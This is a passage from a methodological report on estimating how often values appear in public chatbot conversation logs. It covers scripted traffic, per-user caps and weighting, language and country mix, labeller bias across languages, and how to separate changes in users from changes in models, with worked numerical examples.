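LMSYS-Chat-1M has no addresses to cluster on, so Kireyev grouped its conversations by near-identical prompts instead. This accounts for some of the dependence between conversations but can miss much of it. In the WildChat sample for GPT-3.5-turbo, clustering by prompt gave an interval of 0.3 to 16.0 points, so the effect would still count as significant.

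### Comparing the remedies

In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 conversations, 3,000 come from a script, and 90% of those are labeled "thoroughness". The other 7,000 come from 3,500 people with two conversations each, and 5% of these conversations have that label. The overall rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%, about six times the rate in the conversations from people.

The table shows the effect of each remedy if the script used one address and if it spread its requests evenly over 1,000 addresses.

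| Remedy | Script on one address | Script on 1,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% (± 0.9 points) | 30.5% (± 0.9 points) |
| Delete conversations with the script's template | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Keep at most ten conversations per address | 5.1% | 30.5% |
| Give every address equal weight | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Keep everything, cluster errors by address | 30.5% (± 35 points) | 30.5% (± 1.3 points) |

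If the script uses one address, a cap of ten conversations per address leaves 7,010 conversations, of which about 359 carry the label, so the rate is 5.1%. If it uses 1,000 addresses, each accounts for only three conversations and the cap removes nothing. Clustering by address also fails then, because it gives a narrow interval around the wrong rate. Only a search for repeated text finds the script, so an analyst should group conversations by their opening text before applying a cap.

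Deleting traffic works best when there is strong evidence that it is scripted and the target population contains only people, but filtering can gradually narrow the population. After removing scripted accounts, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* kept only users with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, which cut 92,557 users to 16,573. It then used a language model to score how far each person treated the chatbot as a personal assistant rather than a programming interface or a jailbreak target, and excluded those with low scores. That makes sense for studying personalisation, but a value rate calculated from the remaining users would describe an unusually committed group.

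Capping the number of conversations per user avoids having to decide which users are scripts, and it keeps some data from every source. But the number is arbitrary, and the cap discards most conversations from people who really do talk to a chatbot every day. Calculating the rate with caps of 1, 10 and 100, drawing each user's conversations at random, shows how much the choice matters. If the results barely differ, heavy sources have little effect on the estimate.

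Weighting users equally is appropriate only when an estimate is meant to describe users. In WildChat, equal weighting also counts some addresses that appear only once as whole users, when each is just one of several addresses used by a heavier user or a script.

Cluster-robust errors change the interval but not the estimate. They are appropriate when the heavy users belong in the target population, as the fiction writers do if the aim is to describe everything that happened on WildChat. In the one-address example, the interval of 35 points either side is too wide to be useful, but its width shows that the estimate depends on a single source. Analysts should also use clustered errors after deleting or capping, because the remaining conversations still come in groups.

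### When jailbreak attempts belong in the estimate

An estimate for everything that happened on a service should include jailbreak attempts, since people do send them. It should also include scripted requests if the target population includes API traffic. An estimate of how people talk to a chatbot should leave out scripted requests but keep jailbreak attempts that people typed or pasted.

If the target is a different product, jailbreak attempts should be weighted by their share of that product's conversations, not their share of the corpus. Suppose harm prevention appears in 50% of jailbreak attempts and 2% of other conversations. In a corpus where attempts make up 6% of conversations, the overall rate is 4.9%. For a product where they make up 1%, it would be 2.5%. Outsiders rarely know the product's share, but they can publish the two rates separately and let readers combine them under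 different assumptions. Even weighting by the right share doesn't correct for differences in wording, since someone who could lose an account may phrase a request more cautiously than WildChat's anonymous visitors.

A study of how well a model resists attack needs only the jailbreak attempts. The analyst must decide whether to count each use, each distinct prompt or each person once, because a few popular prompts or persistent users can determine the result. Each distinct prompt should probably count once if the study measures resistance to varied attacks, but every use should count if it measures how much unsafe text the model produced.

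## Accounting for language and country

A corpus may still have the wrong mix of languages after an analyst has removed scripts and limited heavy users. The mix can affect a value rate because people who write in different languages may ask for different things, and a model may answer the same request differently in each language.

### Languages and countries in the public corpora

Zhao and colleagues compared the languages in WildChat with those in other corpora. The table gives percentages of turns.

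| Corpus | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 92.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| WildChat | 52.9 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 14.7 |

English makes up a smaller share of WildChat's conversations than of its turns. The 478,498 English conversations that Potts and Sudhof started with are 46% of the original release. If the conversation and turn counts use the same language labels, English conversations averaged about 2.9 turns and the others about 2.2, so a rate per turn gives English more weight than a rate per conversation. In the public version of WildChat-4.8M, about 44% of conversations are in English.

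IP addresses place 21.6% of WildChat's users in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. Britain, Germany and France have between 3% and 4% each. The United States, Britain and Canada together account for 27% of addresses, while 53% of turns are in English. Addresses and turns are different units, but much of the English probably came from people in other countries. An English-only subset therefore can't be treated as a sample of Americans, or even of native speakers.

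It is hard to say how far this is from the geography of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person on individual plans, and a country's rank can't be converted into its share of traffic. For example, a hypothetical country of 5 million people who each send eight messages a week would rank above a country of 200 million who each send two, but the larger country would send ten times as many messages.

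The ranks show where use is growing. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most, and use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than in the rest of the world. Spanish makes up only 2.7% of WildChat's turns, so an analyst using WildChat to describe ChatGPT use today would probably have to give Spanish more weight.

Country also affects what people ask for. According to OpenAI, 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide involve making, analysing or finding images and other media, but the share is more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. WildChat's text chatbots could not have attracted many such requests, so the corpus misses a larger share of Brazilians' ChatGPT use than of most other people's.

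### Why WildChat contains so much Russian and Chinese

The mix of languages and countries probably arises because a free research interface attracts people who can't get the commercial product. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong during the period the original WildChat covers, and those three places accounted for 30% of its IP addresses.

The other corpora offer some support for this. Spanish, French and German together make up similar shares of turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M (5.4%) and WildChat (7.4%), but Chinese and Russian together make up 5.2% in the former and 25.0% in the latter. Both websites were free and neither required an account, so those features alone can't explain the difference. However, most conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were with open models, whereas WildChat offered only OpenAI's models, which people in Russia and China could not easily get elsewhere.

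ShareGPT may not offer further support. Its contributors needed access to ChatGPT and wrote almost no Chinese or Russian, but they also wrote hardly any Spanish or German, so ShareGPT may simply have attracted English speakers.

Enthusiasm for AI could be another explanation. In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) analysed 6.8 million tweets in 14 languages from June 2020 to May 2023. For each language, they divided the number of tweets about AI tools by the usual daily number of tweets, then compared the result with that for English. Chinese scored 1.67, so unusual interest may account for part of its share of WildChat. Russian scored only 0.47, so interest is a poor explanation for its share. This is weak evidence about China or Russia, since both governments restricted access to Twitter and many of these tweets may come from people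 living abroad.

WildChat's timestamps and country labels allow two better tests. Italy had banned ChatGPT before WildChat began collecting conversations on 9 April 2023, and the service returned at the end of that month. If people came to WildChat because they couldn't reach ChatGPT, Italy's share of conversations should have been higher in April than in the following months.

The other test uses the period from July to October 2023, when Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 chatbot because of its cost. During those months they offered only GPT-3.5, which people in most countries could already use for free on ChatGPT. If the access explanation is right, the combined share of Russia and China should have risen during the suspension and fallen afterwards. A popular link on a Russian forum could also raise Russia's share for a while, but that rise would match the dates of the suspension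 only by coincidence.

If the access explanation is right, WildChat users who write in different languages also differ in why they use it. Someone in Moscow may have used WildChat as an everyday chatbot, for recipes and family quarrels as well as work, while someone in Chicago used ChatGPT for those things and came to WildChat for free GPT-4 or anonymity. The Russian conversations might then resemble ordinary consumer use more closely than the English ones do. If an analyst found more warmth in the Russian conversations, the difference could come from users' reasons for using WildChat rather than from an effect of the language on the model.

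Habits may differ between languages even among users of the same product. Murayama and colleagues studied screenshots of ChatGPT conversations on Twitter and found that Chinese-speaking users mainly used ChatGPT as a substitute for a search engine. Italian speakers more often asked it to solve problems, or used it for entertainment and creative work. People chose which screenshots to post, so these differences may partly reflect what each community likes to share.

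### Claude's values in 20 languages

A developer can compare languages within one product. Anthropic did this in its July 2026 study, using about 5,000 subjective conversations for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of Claude.ai's 20 most common languages. The labeller checked Claude's replies against the list of 339 values and also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Anthropic controlled for the last three to compare similar requests.

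The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together. Warm replies, for example, are often encouraging and less often rigorous. The researchers summarised these patterns in four axes, each running from one group of values to another. The table lists some of the values at each end and the languages that Anthropic's article highlights.

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end | Languages named |
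|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–Rigor | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–Brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor–Execution | honesty, transparency | results orientation, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

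Claude's responses differ most between languages on Warmth–Rigor and Candor–Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good the plan is.

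Anthropic doesn't know why this happens. Claude has much less training data in some languages than in others, and the data may be of a different kind, such as mostly professional writing. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language, in which case some of the variation could be desirable.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This figure measures how well the axes summarise the 339 value labels, not how much of the variation is due to language. The summary is fairly rough, although any four dimensions would capture only 1.2% (4/339) if all the values varied equally and independently. Claude could therefore express a value such as respect for elders much more often in one language without much change in that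 language's position on any axis.

A language's position on an axis also doesn't show how often Claude expresses a particular value in that language. A language may sit nearer the warm end because Claude expresses more warmth in it or less rigor. The ends of two of the axes aren't true opposites. As The Decoder notes, depth and brevity can appear in the same conversation, as can candor and execution, so a middling score may mean both or neither. Calculating the rate of a single value, such as honesty in Dutch, requires the underlying labels.

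Anthropic's published model scores give a sense of scale. They are in standard deviations (σ) from the mean of all conversations in the sample. Opus 4.7 sits 0.24σ towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 0.14σ towards deference, a gap of 0.38σ. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Differences between the three models account for less than 3% of the variance on the deference–caution axis. With about 15,000 conversations per language, the standard error of a language's average is about 0.008σ if the conversations are independent. A difference between languages can therefore be statistically clear but too small for most users to notice.

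The article describes Opus 4.7 as leaning the most towards rigor, but the scores suggest that Opus 4.6 leans slightly more. Because the three models have equal samples, their scores on each axis should average about zero. Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.17σ towards warmth and Opus 4.6 scores 0.10σ towards rigor, which leaves about 0.07σ towards rigor for Opus 4.7.

### From equal samples to a typical score

Sampling equally from each language makes the scores for rarer languages much more precise. If a language accounts for 0.5% of Claude's traffic, a random sample of the same total size would contain about 500 conversations in that language per model instead of 5,000, and the margin of error for each model's score in that language would be about three times as wide.

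English makes up only 5% of the sample, and the zero point of each axis is the sample's average. So when Anthropic says that Claude leans towards rigor in English, it is comparing English almost entirely with other languages. If English makes up most of the traffic, a typical Claude conversation also leans towards rigor relative to that average.

The example below shows how much this can matter. Its scores are illustrative but follow the direction of Anthropic's results, with negative numbers for rigor and positive ones for warmth. The 14 languages in the "Other" row average +0.03σ, so the equal-weight average of all 20 languages is exactly zero. The shares are fractions of turns in the two public corpora.

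| Language | Illustrative score | Share of WildChat | Share of LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.24σ | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Russian | −0.18σ | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| Chinese, Spanish, French, German | 0 | 20.8% | 7.9% |
| Other | +0.03σ | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| **Weighted average** | | **−0.14σ** | **−0.19σ** |

For WildChat, the weighted average is 0.529 × (−0.24) + 0.116 × (−0.18) + 0.147 × 0.03 = −0.14. A model that behaves identically in both corpora would look about 0.05σ more rigorous in LMSYS-Chat-1M, only because more of that corpus's users write in English. That is about a sixth of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on this axis. Using the equal-weight average of zero for either corpus would be off by three to four times the difference between the two corpora.

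Many studies keep only the English conversations. Doing so would lower the WildChat average from −0.14σ to −0.24σ, about twice the change that results from switching corpora.

The two corpora have fairly similar scores partly because Russian, which is common in WildChat, is close to English on this axis. If Russian scored +0.18σ instead, the gap between the corpora would grow from 0.05σ to 0.08σ. An analyst therefore has to repeat the calculation for each value, since a language mix that hardly affects warmth could affect candor a good deal.

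A real calculation would need two changes. The weights should be shares of conversations in the target population, not shares of turns, because Anthropic's scores describe conversations. Those shares would also have to come from outside the sample, because Anthropic fixed the sample's shares in advance.

The scores should also be calculated before applying the controls. Controlled scores measure whether Claude treats the same request differently in Hindi and in Russian, but they don't describe the responses Hindi speakers actually get. If Hindi speakers ask for personal advice more often, or write more warmly and get warmth in return, the controls remove the effect of those differences from the scores.

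### Mistakes about language and location

These calculations depend on each conversation having the right language label. Zhao and colleagues labelled every turn in WildChat with lingua-py, a program that predicts the language of a text. A message containing only "ok", a surname or a block of code offers little evidence of its language. Hindi typed in Latin letters may be labelled as another language. If a user pastes a Russian contract and asks in English for a summary, the message is mostly Russian and the reply is probably English. Since the labeller judges values in the model's replies, it is usually better to record the reply's language.

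Small error rates in language detection distort results most for languages with few conversations. In a hypothetical corpus, 98% of conversations are in English and 2% in Hindi, and warmth appears in 20% of the English ones and 30% of the Hindi ones. If the detector labels all the Hindi conversations correctly but also labels 1% of the English ones as Hindi, a third of the "Hindi" group is really English. The measured rate for Hindi falls to 26.7% while the English rate stays at 20%, so the measured difference between the languages shrinks by a third.

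Detector errors can also inflate counts of languages. Zhao and colleagues counted 68 languages in WildChat, including every language detected in more than 100 user prompts. In a corpus of 2.6 million turns, a language could meet that threshold if the detector wrongly assigned it about one turn in 26,000. An analyst should read a sample of the conversations assigned to a rare language before reporting a value rate for it.

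Country labels can be wrong when people use a virtual private network (VPN). Zhao and colleagues looked up each network address in GeoLite2, a database of address locations. A VPN routes traffic through a server somewhere else, so someone in Shanghai who uses a server in Tokyo appears to be in Japan. People have the most reason to use a VPN where a government or company blocks services. Hong Kong, with about 7.5 million people, supplied more of WildChat's addresses than Britain did, and some of Hong Kong's addresses may belong to VPN servers that people on the mainland use.

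WildChat's records include the languages each user's browser accepts. If an IP address is in Japan but the browser and the messages are in Chinese, the user may be on a VPN, or may be a Chinese student in Tokyo. For most questions about values, the language of the conversation is more reliable than the country.

Filters meant for other purposes can make the problem worse. A busy VPN server could easily exceed Hicke and Tomlinson's limit of three languages per IP address, so their rule probably removed some of the people who needed a VPN to reach a chatbot.

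### Mistakes about values

The labeller can also treat languages differently. The value names in both of Anthropic's studies are in English, and some ideas have no close English equivalent. The Japanese word *omoiyari* roughly means anticipating another person's needs and acting on them without being asked. A labeller with an English checklist might label a reply that shows *omoiyari* as "warmth" or as "accommodation". "Warmth" would move the conversation along the Warmth–Rigor axis, while "accommodation" would move it mainly along the Deference–Caution axis.

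An error in one label can affect several axes. "Transparency", for example, is among the strongest contributors to both rigor and candor, so if the labeller detected it more easily in English than in Arabic, English would shift towards both. Anthropic finds that English leans towards caution, rigor, depth and candor, and Arabic towards the opposite side of all four axes. Claude may really behave that way, but a labeller that detected subtle reasoning and caveats less well in Arabic would produce much the same pattern.

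There is some reason to worry about this because the labeller, Sonnet 4.6, was one of the three models under study. Anthropic expected differences between languages partly because its earlier tests had found that Claude's knowledge and handling of sensitive requests vary by language. A labeller from the same family may well have similar weaknesses.

A labeller's errors can make two languages appear to differ when they do not. Suppose 30% of replies are truly warm in both English and Hindi, and the labeller correctly identifies 90% of them in each language. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other English replies and 15% of the other Hindi replies as warm, because it mistakes conventional politeness for warmth. The measured rates are then 30.5% for English and 37.5% for Hindi, a gap of 7 points that more data would not close.

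If native speakers check enough labels to estimate both kinds of error, an analyst can correct the rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

For Hindi this gives (37.5 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 30%. The analyst needs separate error rates for each language, which an overall accuracy figure can't provide. Reviewers checked 80 conversations for Huang and colleagues, so even an equal split across 20 languages would have given only four per language.

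The Decoder reports that, for the 2026 study, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translation test is sound because a translation should express the same values as the original, so any change in the labels suggests that the labeller caused it. Still, Anthropic doesn't rule out remaining bias.

The smallest bias this test could detect depends on the number of conversations per language. The standard error of an average score would be about 0.04σ with 800 conversations in each language and 0.1σ with 100, which is as large as some of the differences between models. Comparing each conversation with its own translation would reduce these errors by an amount that depends on how consistently the labeller treats each pair.

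A deeper limitation of translation is that translated text keeps traces of its source language. *Multilingual & Cultural Annotation* (2025), a set of lecture slides, cites work in which a program distinguished translated text from native text with over 85% accuracy. The slides give the example of Turkish translations that keep English word order. An English reply translated into Hindi may therefore lack the polite phrases that Claude uses when it answers a Hindi speaker. If the labeller misreads those phrases, a test on translated text could miss the error.

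Native speakers' judgements of replies that Claude originally wrote in their language would be better evidence, but reviewers' rating habits also vary by country. According to *Multilingual & Cultural Annotation*, American annotators use the full range of a rating scale, Japanese annotators avoid the extremes, and annotators in the Gulf lean towards the positive end. These are broad generalisations from teaching material, so an analyst shouldn't use them as correction factors. It would be safer to ask reviewers yes-or-no questions with examples, and to have some bilingual reviewers judge replies in both their languages.

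Murayama and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving each language its own baseline. They had to use a different program for each language to score how positive tweets were, so the raw scores weren't comparable. Tweets about chatbots scored higher in Korean (0.199) than in French (0.130), but ordinary tweets scored 0.279 in Korean and 0.051 in French. Relative to these baselines, the French tweets about chatbots were more positive than usual and the Korean ones were less positive.

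An analyst could do the same for warmth by running the labeller on replies that people wrote to similar questions in each language. If the labeller found warmth in 40% of human replies in Hindi and 30% in English, a 10-point gap between Claude's Hindi and English replies would match the gap between people's replies. This baseline reflects both real differences in how people talk and the labeller's errors, so comparing Claude with it shows whether Claude is warm by local standards. An analyst who wants to know whether Claude is warmer in Hindi than in English still needs the corrected rates.

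## Separating changes in users from changes in models

A value may become more common in a log corpus between January and June because the model changed, new people joined, existing users started asking for other things, or the service switched off one of its models for a while. A monthly chart of how often the value appears can look the same in all four cases.

To separate changes in users from changes in models, an analyst needs the date of each conversation, a way to recognise returning users, and the model snapshot (the fixed, dated version of the model that wrote the reply).

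### Splitting a trend into its parts

Suppose an analyst compares two months. Some people use the service in both (stayers), some only in the first (leavers) and some only in the second (newcomers). Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' value rates in the two months, L the leavers' rate and N the newcomers' rate. If leavers supply a share l of the first month's conversations and newcomers a share n of the second month's, the overall rate changes by exactly

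(S₂ − S₁) + n × (N − S₂) + l × (S₁ − L).

The three terms are the change among stayers, the effect of gaining newcomers who differ from stayers, and the effect of losing leavers who differed from stayers. The table gives an invented example.

| | Share of January conversations | Warm in January | Share of June conversations | Warm in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
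| Leavers | 40% | 5% | – | – |
| Newcomers | – | – | 70% | 24% |
| Everyone | 100% | 8% | 100% | 20.4% |

Warmth rises by 12.4 points, but only 2 of those points come from a change among users who stayed. The arrival of new users accounts for 8.4 points, and the departure of others accounts for the remaining 2.

The 2-point rise among stayers could come from a new snapshot or from new requests. If the January snapshot was still running in June and stayers' conversations with it also went from 10% to 12%, the model can't be the cause, although the service may have changed the instructions or filters around it. To isolate the model's effect, the analyst can compare two snapshots in months when both were running, using only people who used both. Even then, people may save their harder or more personal requests for the newer model. Chatbot Arena's anonymous comparisons avoid this problem because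 the site picks the models at random.

In WildChat, a person whose IP address changes looks like one leaver and one newcomer. If addresses change at random, this distorts the split very little, because the false newcomers have the same value rate as the stayers. The main effect is that there are fewer stayers to measure. Shared addresses are a worse problem, since two strangers on one network can look like a single person whose habits changed.

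Analysts can also compare cohorts, which are groups of users who started at about the same time. This comparison can't fully separate the effects of start date, experience and calendar date, because any two of them determine the third. If warmth rises by one point a month for everyone, the service may be getting warmer at that rate. But the same data would result if warmth rose by a point with each month of a user's experience and each new cohort started a point higher than the last. A sudden jump on the day of a model release is easier to interpret, because experience builds up gradually and analysts can exclude users who arrived after the release.

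None of these methods works on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has neither dates nor user identifiers. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 on 27 June 2023, in the middle of the collection period, so conversations labelled GPT-3.5-Turbo may come from two snapshots that nobody can separate. Differences between models can also reflect when their conversations took place. Llama 2 and Claude 2 came out in July 2023, so their conversations all date from the last weeks of collection, while Vicuna's may come from any part of it.

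### New and established users of Bing Copilot

Conversations on Bing Copilot changed more because new users arrived than because existing users changed. Hicke and Tomlinson compared each user's conversations from the first quarter of their active days with those from the last quarter. The changes across all Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 were about three times as large as these changes within individuals.

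Over those six months, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. What low-activity users used Copilot for did not change significantly, and the changes among more active users were mostly much smaller than those in the population. The average number of user messages per conversation rose by about half across the population, but moderately active users' conversations got shorter, so reading the population trend as a change in habits would get the direction wrong for them.

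To find the source of the population trends, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped users who were active on only one to four days by when they first appeared. Later arrivals differed from earlier ones in the same ways that the population had changed. The researchers conclude that new users with different habits drove the trends.

This is probably right, but the end of the study period may exaggerate it. A future heavy user who joined in mid-September had only two weeks to be active and could easily have had just four active days by the end. They would then be grouped with people who tried Copilot and lost interest. Heavy users behave differently from the start, so the latest joiners classed as light users would look more like heavy users even if newcomers hadn't changed. The effect is limited because light users far outnumber heavy ones. An analyst can avoid it by classifying everyone on their first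 30 days and leaving out those who joined in the final 30.

People with so few active days used the product close to the date they joined, so a change to Copilot in July would look like a change in July's newcomers. The best evidence against a product change as the explanation is the flat histories of established users, since it should have affected them too.

According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use took place within cohorts, or groups of users who had signed up at the same time. But a cohort's use can change even if nobody in it starts asking for anything new. For example, if half of a cohort's messages are about work and the people who send them move to a company account, the cohort's remaining messages are all personal.

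OpenAI published figures in June 2026 that follow individual users. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is weak evidence of changing habits because it is a running total and can only go up. Someone who had used the chatbot only to write emails would double their count by asking for one recipe. The sample covers accounts created from 15 October 2025 and activity up to 31 May 2026, so only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks could be included in the six-month figures.

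The growth in messages matters more for a value rate. If long-standing users send more messages than before, they have more weight in any per-message rate, even if each still asks for the same things in the same proportions.

### How habits form, and what a new model does to them

Users' habits in WildChat also seem to settle early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the opening messages of 139,535 conversations from 7,955 users. They separated each request from the wording around it, turned both into embeddings and counted how many distinct kinds of each a user produced.

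After about five conversations, people had settled on two to four ways of wording a request. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. But people kept making new kinds of requests, at a steady rate of about two for every three conversations. The rate at which a value appears in replies may therefore change even when users' wording is stable, because the values in a reply depend heavily on what the person wants.

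The two studies are more compatible than they might seem, because Hicke and Tomlinson's intent categories are broad. A person's requests for a wedding speech, a cover letter and a limerick would all count as "text generation".

Zhu and colleagues also found that people whose early wording was more varied kept using the service for longer. Following the same users over time therefore selects an unusual group from the start, and changes seen in that group may not apply to people who left.

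People can change how they word their prompts when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used WildChat's GPT-3.5 service and then tried GPT-4. Their last few opening prompts to GPT-3.5 were worded almost identically, but their first opening prompts to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's opening prompts differ from one another. If users reword their requests for a new model, some of the difference between its replies and the old model's comes from the rewording.

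The size of this effect is uncertain. The baseline compares neighbouring conversations, while the test compares successive blocks, and conversations further apart would tend to differ more even if the model stayed the same. A fairer baseline would compare two successive blocks of GPT-3.5 conversations from the same people. Zhu and colleagues also date the GPT-4 service from October 2023, but WildChat contains many conversations from before the service paused that used a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Some of the 246 users may therefore have been returning to a model they already knew.

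Users' habits in the conversations may be out of date. Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the conversations come from 2023 and early 2024, when many people were new to chatbots. People who start using a chatbot today have often used another one for years, and may already have fixed habits.

An analyst can remove users' reactions by sending the same logged opening messages to both models and labelling the replies. This measures how the models differ on identical requests, whereas a comparison of logs also includes how people adapted to each model. The method works only while both models are available. Analysts can still run Vicuna, which generated the replies in about half the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because its weights are downloadable, but they can't query a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

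### WildChat in the summer of 2023

In April and May 2023, the moderation classifier flagged a larger share of WildChat's replies than of its user messages. After June the order reversed and the share of flagged replies dropped sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June.

However, WildChat's GPT-4 service was suspended from July to October, and the suspension began within days of the update. The March 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for 7.1% and 25.0% of all conversations in the corpus. If nearly all of these occurred before July, GPT-4 handled about 22% of the early traffic. In Kireyev's study, this GPT-4 snapshot rarely refused even the riskiest requests, so losing it could have lowered the share of flagged replies without any update. Users who came for GPT-4 may also have left.

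The update is still the more likely main cause. If risky users had simply left, flagged user messages should have fallen along with flagged replies, and the order would not have reversed. The loss of GPT-4 could explain the reversal, but only if its replies were flagged much more often than GPT-3.5's. The rate for GPT-4 would have to be about five and a half times as high for its removal alone to halve the overall rate.

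The pause also ruled out the best comparison, because GPT-4 did not keep running on its March snapshot. If it had, and flagged replies had fallen there too, that would have suggested a change in users. The next best option is to compare GPT-3.5's March and June snapshots using only conversations from the few weeks before and after 27 June, ideally from addresses that appear in both periods.

Zhao and colleagues report that the share of flagged replies kept falling after the update. During the pause, the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 presumably produced almost all the replies. Any fall in the flagged share of that snapshot's replies must have come from changes in what people asked or from changes outside the model, such as a new filter.

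An interruption can also create a trend when no model has changed. Suppose GPT-3.5 admits uncertainty in 10% of conversations and GPT-4 in 20%. If GPT-4 has 22% of traffic in the spring, the overall rate is 12.2%. The rate falls to 10% during the pause in GPT-4 traffic, then rises to 15.5% if GPT-4 returns and reaches 55% of traffic. In WildChat, GPT-4 did overtake GPT-3.5 from January 2024. A chart of the overall rate would show the chatbot admitting uncertainty less often and then more often, while a chart with a separate line for each snapshot would show no change.

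### How ChatGPT's use has changed

The use of commercial products also changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. OpenAI's Signals data now extend this record to September 2026. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-work requests rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026.

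Joining the old and new series would suggest that non-work use has fallen since mid-2025, which could easily be wrong. For the latest release, OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 to a million requests and restated the earlier months. The new series starts almost five points below the old one, although it also starts a month later. If the restatement lowered the mid-2025 figure by a similar amount, non-work use has stayed level or risen slightly since then. Analysts should take every month's figure from the same release.

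Sampling can also change over time. In the notes to the first Signals release, OpenAI explains that it weights messages by day because its logging system has changed. The weights make each day count in proportion to its real traffic within the month. The correction is small, with no weight above 1.5, but a researcher using a less carefully documented log might mistake a change in logging for a change in users.

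Both the users and their requests changed. The table uses figures from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026).

| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
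| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The share of requests from people with feminine names rose by 9.6 points. Even if those people never asked about work and everyone else always did, that increase would account for only 9.6 of the 19.4-point rise in non-work requests. If the non-work share differed between the two groups by a more realistic 20 points, the increase would account for about 2. Most of the rise must have come from something else, such as new countries, new features or people finding more personal uses.

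Some of the missing technical requests may have moved to Codex, which OpenAI excludes from these data. Programmers who switch no longer appear in the figures, even though they may be asking for more help than before.

Consider a hypothetical model that never changes and expresses warmth in 15% of replies to non-work requests and 5% of replies to work requests. Given the Signals shares of work and non-work requests, its overall rate of warmth would have risen from 9.8% in July 2024 to 11.8% in September 2026. The average reply would have become warmer only because the mix of requests changed, so a headline that ChatGPT was getting warmer would be wrong about the model.

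### How old the evidence is

When a corpus was collected is also a source of selection bias, because the corpus can't contain conversations with models released after collection ended. The table lists the main sources with their dates and the models they include.

| Source | Dates of conversations | Models |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 25 models, including Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2 |
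| WildChat, original | April 2023 to April 2024 | Six snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| WildChat-4.8M | March 2023 to July 2025 | Also GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini |
| *Values in the Wild* | One week in February 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | Many versions, in five products |
| Anthropic's 2026 language study | Two weeks in May 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
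| *sharetrawl* | Still growing in September 2026 | Many versions, on nine platforms |

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had newer flagship models than any in the first six rows. Several of the best-known findings describe models that have been out of service for some time, so they are not rates for today's ChatGPT or Claude. They include the rates of toxic replies and successful jailbreaks in the original WildChat, Kireyev's refusal rates for the early GPT-4 versions, and the 17.4% rate for transparency in *Values in the Wild*. The contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2 in LMSYS-Chat-1M is also historical, since few people use those models now.

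Anthropic's 2026 study is much closer to current use, but the company has released new models since May. The three models in the study differed from one another, so readers can't assume that the next model will follow the same pattern.

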